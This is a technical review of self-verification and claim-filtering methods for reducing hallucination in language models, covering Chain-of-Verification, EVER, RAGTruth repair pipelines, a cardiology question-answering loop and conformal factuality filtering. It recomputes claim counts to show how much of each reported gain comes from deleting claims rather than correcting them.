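Language models tend to get a fact right more often when asked about it alone than in a long answer, and two methods from 2023 make use of this. Chain-of-Verification has the model finish a draft, answer questions about it and write a new version. Ever does much the same with each sentence before the model starts the next one.

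Chain-of-Verification and Ever were tested on models such as Llama 65B and GPT-3.5, which much stronger ones have since replaced, and later research has largely turned to other methods. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works, of which only five revise finished claims, none later than 2024. The review concentrates on steering a model's internal state, which probably exaggerates the shift. But Chain-of-Verification remains a common baseline, and its paper reports claim counts alongside FActScore, so readers can work out what the gain consisted of.

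### Four steps with one model

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) use the same model for every step, without a search engine or any other source of outside evidence.

1. The model answers the question as usual.
2. It reads the question and its draft and writes verification questions. If the draft dates the Mexican-American War to 1846–1848, one of them might ask when the war started and ended.
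3. It answers the verification questions.
4. It writes a final answer from the draft and the results of the check.

In one example, ChatGPT lists Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg among politicians born in New York. When asked where each was born, it answers Chicago and Boston, so the final list leaves both out.

The method works only if the answers in step 3 are more accurate than the draft. In one of the experiments below, about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, but the model answered about 70% of the verification questions correctly.

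The variants differ in what the prompt contains during the check. The joint variant writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt. Models tend to repeat text from their prompt, so a false claim in the draft can reappear as the answer to the question meant to test it. The two-step variant answers the questions in a new prompt that omits the draft. The factored variant also omits the draft and puts each question in its own prompt, so the answers can't influence each other. Factor+revise adds another prompt, in which the model compares each fact from the draft with the new answer and labels the fact consistent, inconsistent or partially consistent.

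The wording of the questions also matters. ChatGPT correctly answered 29 July 1957 when asked when Fumio Kishida was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born on 27 July. On the harder of two list tasks, the factored variant reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions.

In the prompt templates for biographies, factor+revise keeps consistent facts, keeps only the consistent part of partially consistent ones, and provides no replacement text for inconsistent ones. If the draft says Marie Curie was born in 1868 and the verification answer is 1867, the model has produced the right year, but the template only has it mark the old fact as inconsistent. The factored variant likewise has the model write a new passage from the facts on which the draft and the check agree. The model could still write 1867 in the last step, but the procedure mostly deletes claims and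 sometimes makes them vaguer.

### The biographies recomputed

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested biographies using the FActScore prompts and an automatic checker built on a Llama model. Llama 65B wrote the drafts after seeing three example biographies. The table gives their scores and claim counts, with supported claims estimated as P × N and unsupported claims as the rest of N. The last column gives F1@K with K = 16.6, the average number of claims in a draft.

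| Version | FActScore | Claims | Supported | Unsupported | F1@16.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 | 0.56 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 0.53 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 0.53 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 0.61 |

The paper describes the last row as a 28% increase in FActScore with "only a relatively small reduction" in the number of facts, although that number fell by 26%.

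Factor+revise cuts the unsupported claims by more than half and loses about 5% of the supported ones. Of the 4.3 claims that disappear, about 3.8 are unsupported. A filter that deleted those claims and wrote nothing new would produce the same numbers. The model may have corrected some claims, but if so, it lost slightly more supported claims than it gained.

The joint and factored variants did worse. They lost about 16% and 20% of the supported claims, respectively, and nearly four in ten of the claims that disappeared were supported. Precision rose by 5 and 8 points, but F1 fell below the draft's. On FActScore alone, the factored variant looks better than the joint one, but its biographies contain slightly fewer supported claims.

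The estimates are too rough to establish the half-claim loss in the last row, and even losses of 1.5 and 1.8 claims are near the limit of what the shortcut can detect. FActScore's length penalty may also distort the scores. With an average of about 12 claims, some of the rewritten biographies probably had fewer than ten, and if the team left the penalty on, the scores understate their precision. The fall in unsupported claims is too large for these errors to explain. On these averages, factor+revise also has a higher F1 than the draft for any K below about 64, so its advantage doesn't depend on a convenient choice of K. A reader gets about nine true statements either way but half as many false ones after the rewrite, which makes the biography better but not more informative.

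With factor+revise, Llama 65B scored higher than ChatGPT (58.7%) and PerplexityAI (61.6%), but its biographies contained far fewer claims. ChatGPT's averaged 34.7 claims, of which about 20 were supported and 14 unsupported. PerplexityAI's averaged 40.8, with about 25 supported and 16 unsupported. Llama's averaged about 9 supported and 3.5 unsupported claims.

### Lists and short questions

Two other tasks ask for lists. For these, the paper reports the average number of right and wrong names per answer, so no estimate is needed. The easier task has 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?", with correct names taken from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The harder one has 55 questions made from Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films.

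| Task and version | Precision | Right names | Wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, draft | 17% | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Easier, joint | 29% | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Easier, two-step | 36% | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Easier, factored | 32% | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Harder, draft | 12% | 0.55 | 4.05 |
| Harder, joint | 15% | 0.30 | 1.69 |
| Harder, two-step | 21% | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Harder, factored | 22% | 0.52 | 1.52 |

On the easier task, the two-step variant more than doubles precision by shortening the average answer from about three and a half names to one, but it loses 36% of the correct names. When K is the length of the draft, F1@K is about 0.17 both before and after revision, and for any larger K, revision lowers it. Dhuliawala and colleagues again call the loss of correct names relatively small. One of their research questions was whether the method can fix or remove errors without reducing the amount of correct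 content, and on this task it can't.

The results look better on the harder task, where the factored variant keeps 0.52 of the 0.55 right names and removes more than half of the wrong ones. But some of the printed figures are inconsistent with each other. The two-step counts give a precision of 49%, not the printed 21%, and the factored counts give 25%, not 22%. If the precision figures are correct, the answers contain more wrong names than the table shows.

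The method clearly corrects answers only on the third task, which has 418 questions with several short answers each, such as who invented the first printing press and in what year. With the factored variant, precision rose from 40% to 50%, and recall, the share of the expected answers that the model gave, rose from 38% to 46%. Deleting answers can't raise recall, so the rewrites must have added correct answers that the drafts lacked, increasing the number of correct answers by about a fifth.

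A likely reason is that these questions fix what the answer must contain. Leaving out a wrong year makes the answer visibly incomplete, whereas a biography can omit a birth year without seeming incomplete. The team also picked factual questions that the model had a fair chance of answering, so it could often find the right answer. This reliance on the model's knowledge also limits the method because, as Huang notes, a model that verifies its own claims draws on the same knowledge that produced them. In the biographies, PerplexityAI, which can search, still did better than Chain-of-Verification on the rarest facts.

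### The clipping check

Dhuliawala and colleagues anticipated the objection about length, arguing that scores for long and short answers are comparable because FActScore is normalised by the number of claims. To check this, they clipped the longest biographies in their comparison to ten sentences. These were written by Llama 2 70B Chat and averaged 64.9 claims before clipping. The score rose only from 41.3% to 42.7%.

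If cutting the end off an answer adds only about a point, shortness alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 15.5 points. For Llama 65B, truncation could match the factor+revise result only if 88% of the last 4.3 claims in the draft were unsupported, compared with 44% of claims in the whole draft. The method must therefore be identifying doubtful claims fairly well.

However, the check doesn't address selective deletion, which the templates call for. Clipping removes claims by their position, whether they are right or wrong, so there is little reason to expect precision to change. Clipping also differs from asking for a short answer, as Zhao and colleagues did, which lets the model choose the facts it is most likely to get right.

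The clipped answers were not especially short, either. If Llama 2 makes as many claims per sentence as ChatGPT did in the original FActScore study (4.4), a ten-sentence answer contains about 44, more than three times as many as a factor+revise biography. On the same assumption, clipping reduced the supported claims from about 27 to 19, a 30% loss, while the score rose slightly. A closer control would have compared the rewritten biographies with ones of about 12 claims requested directly from Llama 65B.

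### Ever checks each sentence as the model writes

Kang, Ni and Yao (2023), in *EVER*, check the text during generation because early errors can lead to later ones ("snowballing"), which a later edit can't easily undo. This is a weak reason for biographies, since Zhao and colleagues found the effect to be small. It is more plausible for multi-step reasoning, where each step uses the one before.

The name stands for real-time verification and rectification. After each sentence, the loop runs as follows:

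- The model lists the factual details in the sentence. From a sentence about the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan, it extracts his profession, his date of birth and the claim that travelling circus performers raised him.
- It turns each detail into a yes/no question.
- It marks each one True, False or Not Enough Information, either from memory ("self-query") or from retrieved evidence.
- If the evidence contradicts a detail, the model revises the sentence to match it. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a detail, the model rewrites the whole sentence, with feedback on what went wrong.
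- The new sentence goes through the check again.

If Ever still can't verify a detail after the rewrite, it hedges in a long answer by keeping the sentence and attaching a "not sure" warning. In a short answer, it declines to answer if no verified alternative is available.

So a contradicted claim gets a real correction, provided the evidence is right. Unverifiable claims are riskier to rewrite. Kang and colleagues had people examine 300 details that the system had marked Not Enough Information. In 65% of cases the evidence did not address the claim, in 15% it was relevant but required a further inference, in 9% the claim was subjective, and in 11% the evidence was enough to settle the claim. Some of these details must be true, and a rewrite can remove them. In self-query mode, the yes/no questions introduce the opposite error, because a model that tends to agree with the question will accept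 false details.

These are some of the biography scores:

| Model | No intervention | Ever, self-query | Ever, retrieved evidence | Retrieval before writing | Retrieval before writing, plus Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 36.8% | 46.7% | 76.9% | 79.4% | 86.4% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.3% | 47.5% | 79.5% | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71.8% | 75.2% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 95.8% |

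The paper's table reports FActScore but not claim counts, so readers can't calculate how many supported claims these biographies contained. Even a perfect filter would have to remove 52% of the 7B model's claims to raise its score from 36.8% to 76.9% by deletion alone. Ever more than doubled the number of supported claims if the rewritten biographies were as long as the originals, but it may have corrected nothing if they were half as long. The design of the loop suggests something closer to the first case, but the published scores fit both. For the two Llama models, retrieving documents before writing did slightly better than correcting with retrieved evidence afterwards.

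Kang and colleagues also report that Ever beats Chain-of-Verification on Llama 65B, 72.9% to 71.4%. They took the 71.4% from the Chain-of-Verification paper, which used a different automatic checker. Both papers also credit their InstructGPT scores to the FActScore study, but one gives 41.1% and the other 52.8%, so a 1.5-point lead does not show that Ever is more accurate.

Ever's smaller experiments do measure completeness. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with one answer each, GPT-3.5 with retrieved documents got 71.3% right. Inviting it to say "I don't know" raised accuracy on the questions it answered to 79.2%, but it declined 14.7% of them, so it got only about 66 to 68 of every 100 questions right. With Ever, accuracy was 82.3% and it declined 5.3%, or about 78 to 82 right answers per 100. (These are ranges because the paper's printed rates don't quite fit its formulas.) Even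 78 is well above the original 71.3, so Ever replaced wrong answers with right ones, while just inviting the model to abstain lost correct answers.

On questions with a list of answers, precision rose from 35.2% to 39.2%. Recall, which treats five correct answers as complete, rose only from 22.8% to 23.3%, so most of the precision gain came from fewer wrong items. On 500 multi-step reasoning questions, where a deleted answer scores nothing, self-query raised the share of exactly correct answers from 32.6% to 34.7%, or about ten more questions. With retrieval before and after each step, Ever scored 51.4%, three points more than a method that retrieves only between steps.

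### Later tests that count completeness

In *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tested factor+revise on Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and scored the answers with VeriScore's F1. They used biographies and three sets of questions that call for long factual answers, and asked the models for as many specific details as possible. They also tested a version of Chain-of-Verification that retrieves passages during the check.

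| Model and method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| with Chain-of-Verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| with Chain-of-Verification and retrieval | 67.4 | 52.6 | 64.0 | 38.2 |
| with retrieval before writing only | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1 | 51.0 | 65.3 | 28.9 |
| with Chain-of-Verification | 44.1 | 38.7 | 51.3 | 25.1 |
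| with Chain-of-Verification and retrieval | 53.5 | 39.5 | 54.6 | 29.1 |
| with retrieval before writing only | 65.9 | 51.8 | 63.9 | 41.4 |

Once recall counts, self-checking no longer improves the larger model's score and greatly lowers the smaller one's. Chen, Li and colleagues report that Chain-of-Verification often produced shorter answers, with high precision but much lower recall. This fits the formula for F1@K, which gives S = F1 × (N + K) / 2, where S is the number of supported claims and N is the number of claims in the answer. If F1 stays level and N falls, S must fall too. Presumably the 8B model also answers its own verification questions less reliably and rejects more true claims. On LongFact, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the 8B model's ordinary answers to the 70B model's 40.6% of the time, and the 8B model's rewritten answers only 8.8% of the time.

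The test isn't a strict replication. The team adapted someone else's implementation, and drafts full of requested details have more content to lose than the 17-claim drafts of 2023. The F1 scores also depend on a constant, K (43 for biographies), which Chen, Kulikov and colleagues consider semi-arbitrary, so they report the number of supported claims instead. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) also accounts for lost content by weighing errors against the information an answer retains. Its method, which makes doubtful claims vaguer, outperformed Chain-of-Verification and six other baselines.

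The closest test for Ever is of a similar system, Ewe, built by Chen, Li and colleagues. Like Ever, Ewe pauses during writing, checks the newest sentence and regenerates it if it contains an error. It keeps the retrieved passages and check results in a memory that the model consults as it writes. With the 70B model, Ewe had the highest F1 on all four sets, exceeding retrieval alone by 0.9 points on AlpacaFact, the smallest gain, and 5.9 points on biographies, the largest.

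The team also published precision and recall on 50 LongFact prompts. Retrieval alone gave 70.7% precision and 75.6% recall. The best form of feedback raised these to 72.1% and 79.4%, so the answers gained supported claims as well as losing errors. Another form raised precision to 78.1% but lowered recall to 72.5%, the usual trade of content for precision. Regenerating a faulty sentence without telling the model what was wrong helped only slightly. Listing the claims to avoid often backfired, because the model sometimes wrote the false claim anyway and added a note that it wasn't factual.

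One weakness of these results is that Ewe's internal checker uses the same models as VeriScore, so Ewe can fit its text to the metric as it writes. Six annotators agreed with VeriScore about equally well on sentences from Ewe and from retrieval alone, but the sample was only 120 judgments.

Systems of this kind differ in how much new evidence they have for the rewrite. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (2025) describes a system that also verifies and repairs an answer sentence by sentence, but its refiner receives only the passages or examples in the original prompt. Such a refiner can use that evidence better than the first attempt did, but it has no new facts to replace the ones it removes.

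## Deleting, replacing or rewriting claims that a source does not support

Chain-of-Verification and Ever each delete some claims and correct others, so their scores can't show how much either contributes. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compares three ways of handling the same set of doubtful claims: deleting them, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them. Human labels mark the unsupported passages in its test answers, so it is possible to count how many supported claims deletion removes.

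### Three repairs for the same claims

The answers come from *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied documents. They include replies to everyday questions, news summaries, and overviews of restaurants and bars based on Yelp records. Two annotators read each answer and marked the passages that contradicted the documents or went beyond them. "Unsupported" here therefore means unsupported by those documents, even if the statement is true.

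Mulakkayala and colleagues first ran a detector, a Llama 2 model trained on RAGTruth, over 2,700 test answers. It flagged 916, of which the annotators had labelled 740 faulty and 176 clean. (It missed another 203 faulty answers, which stayed as they were.) Simple rules then split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, acted as the verifier. The verifier's support score for a claim comes from the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the source supports the claim:

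P(support) = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Claims that score 0.50 or more stay unchanged. The other 3,014 claims, 38% of the total, go to repair.

The simplest repair deletes every unsupported claim. Substitution replaces each claim with the source passage that overlaps most with it, or deletes the claim if the passage fails a check. Rewriting uses a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to generate a new version of the claim. If that version fails the check, the pipeline tries substitution, then deletion. The check rejects any new text that contains a number, date or name missing from the source, and the verifier must also accept the text.

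| Treatment of the 3,014 doubtful claims | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
| Claims left, of 7,926 | 4,912 | 5,678 | 6,284 |
| Average share of the text left | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

Even the rewriting method deletes more than half of the claims it receives.

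Some of the rewrites it does produce only remove content. One answer about a criminal case contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the possible 15-year term but not the arrest date. Deletion removed both facts. Substitution inserted a sentence from the source about the possible term, and the rewriter wrote "She could face 15 years in prison." Substitution and rewriting did better than deletion because they kept the supported half of the claim. But none of the three repairs gave the correct arrest date, so they only removed that part of the claim.

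In another example, the rewriter made a true correction by changing the name of a section on a settings page from "Default browser" to "Web browser", the name in the source. In a third example, substitution replaced a doubtful claim about a restaurant's ambiance with an irrelevant complaint that the menu is "too scattered and overwhelming". A precision metric would count the complaint as a supported claim because it appears in the source, and the retention figures in the table count it as kept text, even though the reader has lost the description of the ambiance.

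### The repair that kept the least scored best

Three models then judged the answers: Qwen 2.5 32B (the same model as the verifier), Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Each judge listed the unsupported passages it found in an answer, and a single one was enough to label the whole answer hallucinatory.

| Judge | Untouched | Deletion | Substitution | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
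| Llama | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked deletion best, substitution second and rewriting worst, although Llama's gap between substitution and rewriting could be due to chance. The design nearly guarantees this order. Deletion leaves only claims that the verifier accepted, and the other two methods produce the same answer with extra sentences. An extra sentence can give the judge something new to mark but will rarely make it miss something else.

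Shorter answers also have fewer chances to contain an error. Deletion cut the average answer from about 8.7 claims to 5.4. If errors fell on claims at random, Qwen's figure of 93.6% of answers with at least one error would imply an error rate of about 27% per claim, and an answer of 5.4 claims would contain an error about 82% of the time. On this rough model, deleting claims at random would produce about 12 of the 39 points that deletion gained under Qwen. The other 27 would come from the verifier's choice of which claims to delete.

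The judges are unreliable. Before any repair, Qwen labelled 74.4% of the 176 clean answers hallucinatory, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48. Gemma labels almost every answer hallucinatory, so its rates have little room to fall. Qwen's rate may have dropped so much partly because deletion removes claims that Qwen itself had already doubted.

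Mulakkayala and colleagues describe the three methods as points on a trade-off between grounding and preserved content, and decline to rank them.

### Deletion recounted with human labels

The human labels allow a test of the verifier that doesn't depend on the judges. The team located 6,921 of the 7,926 claims in the original answers and treated a claim as unsupported if it overlapped a passage that the annotators had marked. This gave 1,206 unsupported claims and 5,715 supported ones. At the 0.50 threshold, the verifier flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 were unsupported and 1,549 were supported.

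The paper reports the verifier's accuracy but not how deletion changes the answers, which can be worked out by subtracting these counts. The table gives the results for three of the seven thresholds tested. F1@K is calculated from the totals, with K set to the average number of claims in a draft.

| Delete claims scoring below | Claims left | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
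| No deletion | 6,921 | 5,715 | 1,206 | 82.6% | 0.83 |
| 0.10 | 4,871 | 4,617 | 254 | 94.8% | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 4,337 | 4,166 | 171 | 96.1% | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 3,606 | 3,498 | 108 | 97.0% | 0.66 |

At the threshold used in the experiment, precision rises by 13.5 points, but the answers lose 27% of their supported claims. About 60% of the deletions are mistakes, the same share as for the imaginary filter in the first section, and precision rises anyway for the same reason. F1@K falls at every threshold in the table.

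Stricter thresholds remove more supported claims for each unsupported one. Moving the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 removes another 83 unsupported claims and 451 supported ones. Moving it from 0.50 to 0.90 removes 63 unsupported claims and 668 supported ones, a ratio of more than ten to one, and raises precision by less than a point. The effect of a threshold also varies by task. At 0.50, the verifier sent 49.6% of the claims in question answering to repair but only 34.3% of those in news summaries.

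These counts are approximate because they leave out the 1,005 claims that the team couldn't locate, 430 of which the verifier flagged. The overlap rule also treats a claim as wholly unsupported if any part of it is unsupported, which presumably happened with the claim about the arrest and the prison sentence. Deletion therefore loses more supported information than the 1,549 claims suggest.

A larger problem is that the annotators missed some errors. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth answers raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. They then rechecked almost the whole test set themselves and found hallucinations in 676 answers that the original annotators had left unmarked. They may have overcounted, because the two reviewers looked only at cases where a language model had disagreed with the original labels. Even so,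 some of the 1,549 apparent mistakes must have been justified deletions.

Suppose half of the deleted claims labelled as supported were actually unsupported, and all the other labels are correct. The drafts would then have had about 4,940 supported claims instead of 5,715. Deletion would look much better, since it would have raised precision from 71% to 96%, but it would still have removed about 16% of the supported claims.

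The same uncertainty affects the 176 "clean" answers, which had no annotated errors. The pipeline edited 83.5% of them, compared with 98.1% of the faulty ones. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it edited and left the clean answers with 74.6% of their text, while rewriting kept 90.0%. Going by the original labels, these answers started at 100% precision, so deletion could only remove supported claims. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that a fair number of these answers did contain errors, and Mulakkayala and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the edits removed missed errors or damaged sound answers.

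### A loop that keeps rewriting until the verifier accepts the answer

Rewriting a true claim can make it false, whereas deleting it only removes it. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, counted how often rewriting made true claims false in a system that answers questions from the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. They wrote 160 questions, 100 of them about realistic patients, and Baghirli, a practising internist, reviewed all the questions.

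GPT-5.4 first answers a question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge. GPT-4.1 mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into claims. For each general medical claim, a search retrieves five guideline passages, and GPT-4.1 mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. It doesn't check claims about the individual patient, since a guideline can't confirm them.

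If the verifier refutes any claims, GPT-5.4 receives them with a one-sentence reason for each and instructions to fix those problems and keep everything else. The new answer is split and checked the same way. This repeats for up to three rounds of rewriting, stopping early if the verifier refutes nothing.

This system leaves unverifiable claims in the answer, so it intervenes far less than the RAGTruth pipeline, which repairs any claim that the verifier marks as doubtful. Over 1,920 answers (three runs per question with four versions of the search), the verifier refuted 606 claims in the first pass and accepted 14,274.

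The team then audited all 606 refutations by hand. Only 284 of the claims, or 47%, were hallucinations. Another 235 were consistent with the guidelines, and the verifier had refuted them by mistake. Of the rest, 50 were correct according to some other source and not directly contradicted by the guidelines, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. Many of the 606 were repeats of one claim across runs and search settings. Grouping the repeats leaves 160 distinct claims, and the team recorded what the loop did to each:

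| Outcome | Hallucination | Correct, refuted by mistake | Correct by another source | Other guideline version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends up correct | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Narrowed to a weaker claim | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Rewritten into an error | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept unchanged | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
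| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

The loop fixed 38 of the 59 hallucinations and brought six claims into line with the current guideline. The deletion method can't make corrections like these. But the loop also turned 15 correct claims into errors. In these cases the verifier gave GPT-5.4 a false reason to rewrite them, and GPT-5.4 followed it.

It also narrowed 28 claims that were correct or medically defensible. Another source supports 11 of these, but these guidelines don't cover them. Successive rewrites gradually weakened each claim until the verifier no longer refuted it. Masimov and colleagues call this safe but note that it erodes content. The supported-claim count doesn't capture this abstraction, though it would capture the 15 claims that became errors.

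The paper's main result is that the pipeline reduces hallucinated content roughly tenfold, from 284 hallucinations at the first pass to 32 final answers (1.7%) with a genuine error. This compares claims with answers. The final answers contain 49 genuine errors, so the drop is closer to sixfold. Rewriting introduced 17 of those errors. The final answers also contain 27 claims that the verifier still refuted although they had been correct from the start.

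Both ends of the comparison also leave out errors that the verifier never flagged. To estimate these, Baghirli reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong, all near misses, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170. After weighting for how the team chose the sample, they estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims, or about 450, are wrong (confidence interval 95 to 963).

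Adding these to the flagged hallucinations gives about 735 errors in the drafts. If the rewriter left the unflagged errors alone, as its instructions imply, about 500 remained at the end. That is a reduction of about a third, with a confidence interval from a fifth to three fifths. The loop removes errors on balance, but much less thoroughly than a reader would conclude from the 1.7% figure.

Neither study shows how useful the repaired answers are to readers. Mulakkayala and colleagues state that they did not measure completeness, helpfulness or fluency. Baghirli judged whether individual claims were correct, but not whether the final answer would serve a doctor better than the draft.

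### Why false alarms decide how much is lost

In both studies, more than half of the verifier's flags were false alarms, even though the RAGTruth verifier flagged 27% of the supported claims and the cardiology verifier flagged only about 2% of the correct ones. The cardiology drafts contained far fewer real errors to flag, since only about 5% of their claims were wrong, while about 17% of the RAGTruth claims were unsupported.

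Let u be the share of a draft's claims that are unsupported, r the share of those that the verifier flags, and a the share of supported claims that it flags by mistake. Out of N claims, it flags r × u × N errors and a × (1 − u) × N supported claims. Most of its flags are right only if

a < r × u / (1 − u)

For the RAGTruth answers, the right-hand side is 18%, below the actual 27%. With the same r and a draft in which only 5% of claims are unsupported, it would be 4.5%. More accurate drafts therefore require a verifier that raises fewer false alarms, and the same is true of filters that use the writing model's own confidence instead of a verifier.

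Even a much more careful verifier flags some correct claims. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a system for the narrower task of checking page citations in long documents. Its cautious correction policy acted on more than 97% of the errors and left alone 88.0% to 94.7% of the claims that human reviewers had confirmed, depending on the model. But the test set had four times as many errors as correct claims. In a draft of 100 claims with five errors, even the best version would flag about five correct claims along with about five errors.

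What a false alarm costs depends on the repair. In a study of financial question answering, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, list the facts that a complete answer must state correctly and measure how the share that an answer gets right changes (a form of factual recall). If a draft misses a share m of these facts, the expected change is

G = m × f − (1 − m) × d

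where f is the share of missed facts that the repair recovers and d the share of correct facts that it damages. The repair breaks even when m = d / (f + d). Deletion recovers nothing, so f is zero and G can't be positive.

When Guo and colleagues asked models to check and revise their answers against the evidence in one general pass, the revision recovered 8.1% of the missed facts and damaged 6.7% of the correct ones. On those averages, a draft has to miss about 45% of the required facts before the revision recovers more facts than it damages. A version of Chain-of-Verification that could consult the evidence recovered 11.7% and damaged 4.8%, so its break-even point is about 29%.

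Their own method first estimates how much of a draft is wrong and leaves the draft alone if repair is unlikely to help. Otherwise it checks for one suspected kind of error and allows only a local edit or an addition. It recovered 14.6% of the missed facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones, so it gains more facts than it loses when more than about 13% are missed. It did less damage partly because it sent only 54% of drafts to repair.

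Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, write the same balance in terms of errors. If e₀ is the error rate before repair, the rate afterwards is

e₁ = e₀ × (1 − r_d × r_p) + (1 − e₀) × φ × ρ

Here r_d is the share of errors that the verifier detects, r_p the share of detected errors that the rewrite fixes, φ the share of correct claims that the verifier wrongly flags, and ρ the share of those that the rewrite breaks. The first term gives the errors that survive, and the second gives the errors that the repair creates. If a draft has few errors, the repair can remove only a few and can create more than it removes.

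One verifier looks up values in chemical databases and gives the model the right value when it flags an error. With that help, the model corrected 80% to 97% of detected errors, and the error rate for molecular formulas fell from 22% to 4%. When the models criticised their own answers without a database, they corrected 35 answers about formation energies but made 55 correct ones wrong.

A good reference can also cause false alarms if it records something slightly different. For band gaps, a property of semiconductors, the database held computed values, which run 1 to 2 electronvolts below the experimental values that the models usually gave. Of the 116 band-gap values that the simple check flagged as errors, 107 were correct. A correction loop based on the check would have replaced correct experimental values with lower computed ones, and the answers would then have matched the reference.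 The 37 cardiology claims from other guideline versions involve a similar mismatch.

Requiring two verifiers to refute a claim before rewriting it can reduce false alarms. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck all 606 refuted claims against the same passages. It agreed with 383 of the refutations, including 234 of the 284 real hallucinations and 113 of the 235 mistaken refutations. Requiring agreement would have halved these mistakes but let 50 more hallucinations through. It would also have spared nearly half of the 44 claims that rewriting had damaged.

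Some of those 113 remaining mistakes may not be mistakes. Baghirli confirmed the labels only for claims that the audit classed as hallucinations, and Masimov and colleagues want to re-examine the claims that both models refuted. If some of those claims turn out to be wrong, the verifier raised fewer false alarms than the audit suggests, and the loop did less damage.

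## Removing uncertain claims or making them less specific

The pipelines in the previous section needed a document to check claims against. A filter can instead delete the claims the model itself is least confident about. Choosing the cut-off is hard because claims that a model scores at 70 out of 100 may be right far more or far less than 70% of the time, so the score alone isn't enough to tell how many errors would remain with a cut-off of 70.

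### A cut-off with a guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cut-off from labelled examples. The user chooses an error rate α, such as 20%, and the method finds a cut-off at which at least 80% of answers contain no false claim. The method adapts conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns any model's outputs into sets with a known chance of containing the right answer.

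1. The model (GPT-4 in the experiments) answers a question and splits its answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. The score that worked best came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many of them contained the claim.
3. People label every claim in the answers to n calibration questions. Each of these answers then has a safe cut-off, the lowest value at which that cut-off and every higher one leave no false claim. It sits just above the score of the answer's most confident false claim.
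4. The method sorts the n safe cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the k-th, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this value q.
5. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below q, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a text.

The guarantee is

P(the filtered answer contains no false claim) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose there are 49 calibration answers and α is 20%, so k is 40. If the new question is of the same kind as the calibration questions, the safe cut-off for its answer is equally likely to fall in any of 50 positions among theirs. It falls at or below the 40th with probability 40/50, and in that case q is high enough to remove every false claim. The guarantee would hold even with a random confidence score, but the filter would delete more than with a good one.

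The argument requires every answer to have a safe cut-off, even one made up entirely of confident falsehoods. This requirement is met because a high enough cut-off deletes everything, and an empty answer contains no false claims. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, explicitly assume that their method may always decline to answer and that an empty set of claims has a loss of zero. Always returning an empty answer would therefore meet any error target. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge that the cut-off may be so high that answers are uninformative or empty. The guarantee covers only errors and sets no minimum number of supported claims.

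The target is also much stricter than a precision target, since one false claim makes the whole answer a failure. This again favors short answers. If errors were independent, an answer of 20 claims would need each claim to be right 98.9% of the time to meet an 80% target, while an answer of 5 claims would need only 95.6%.

### How many claims survive

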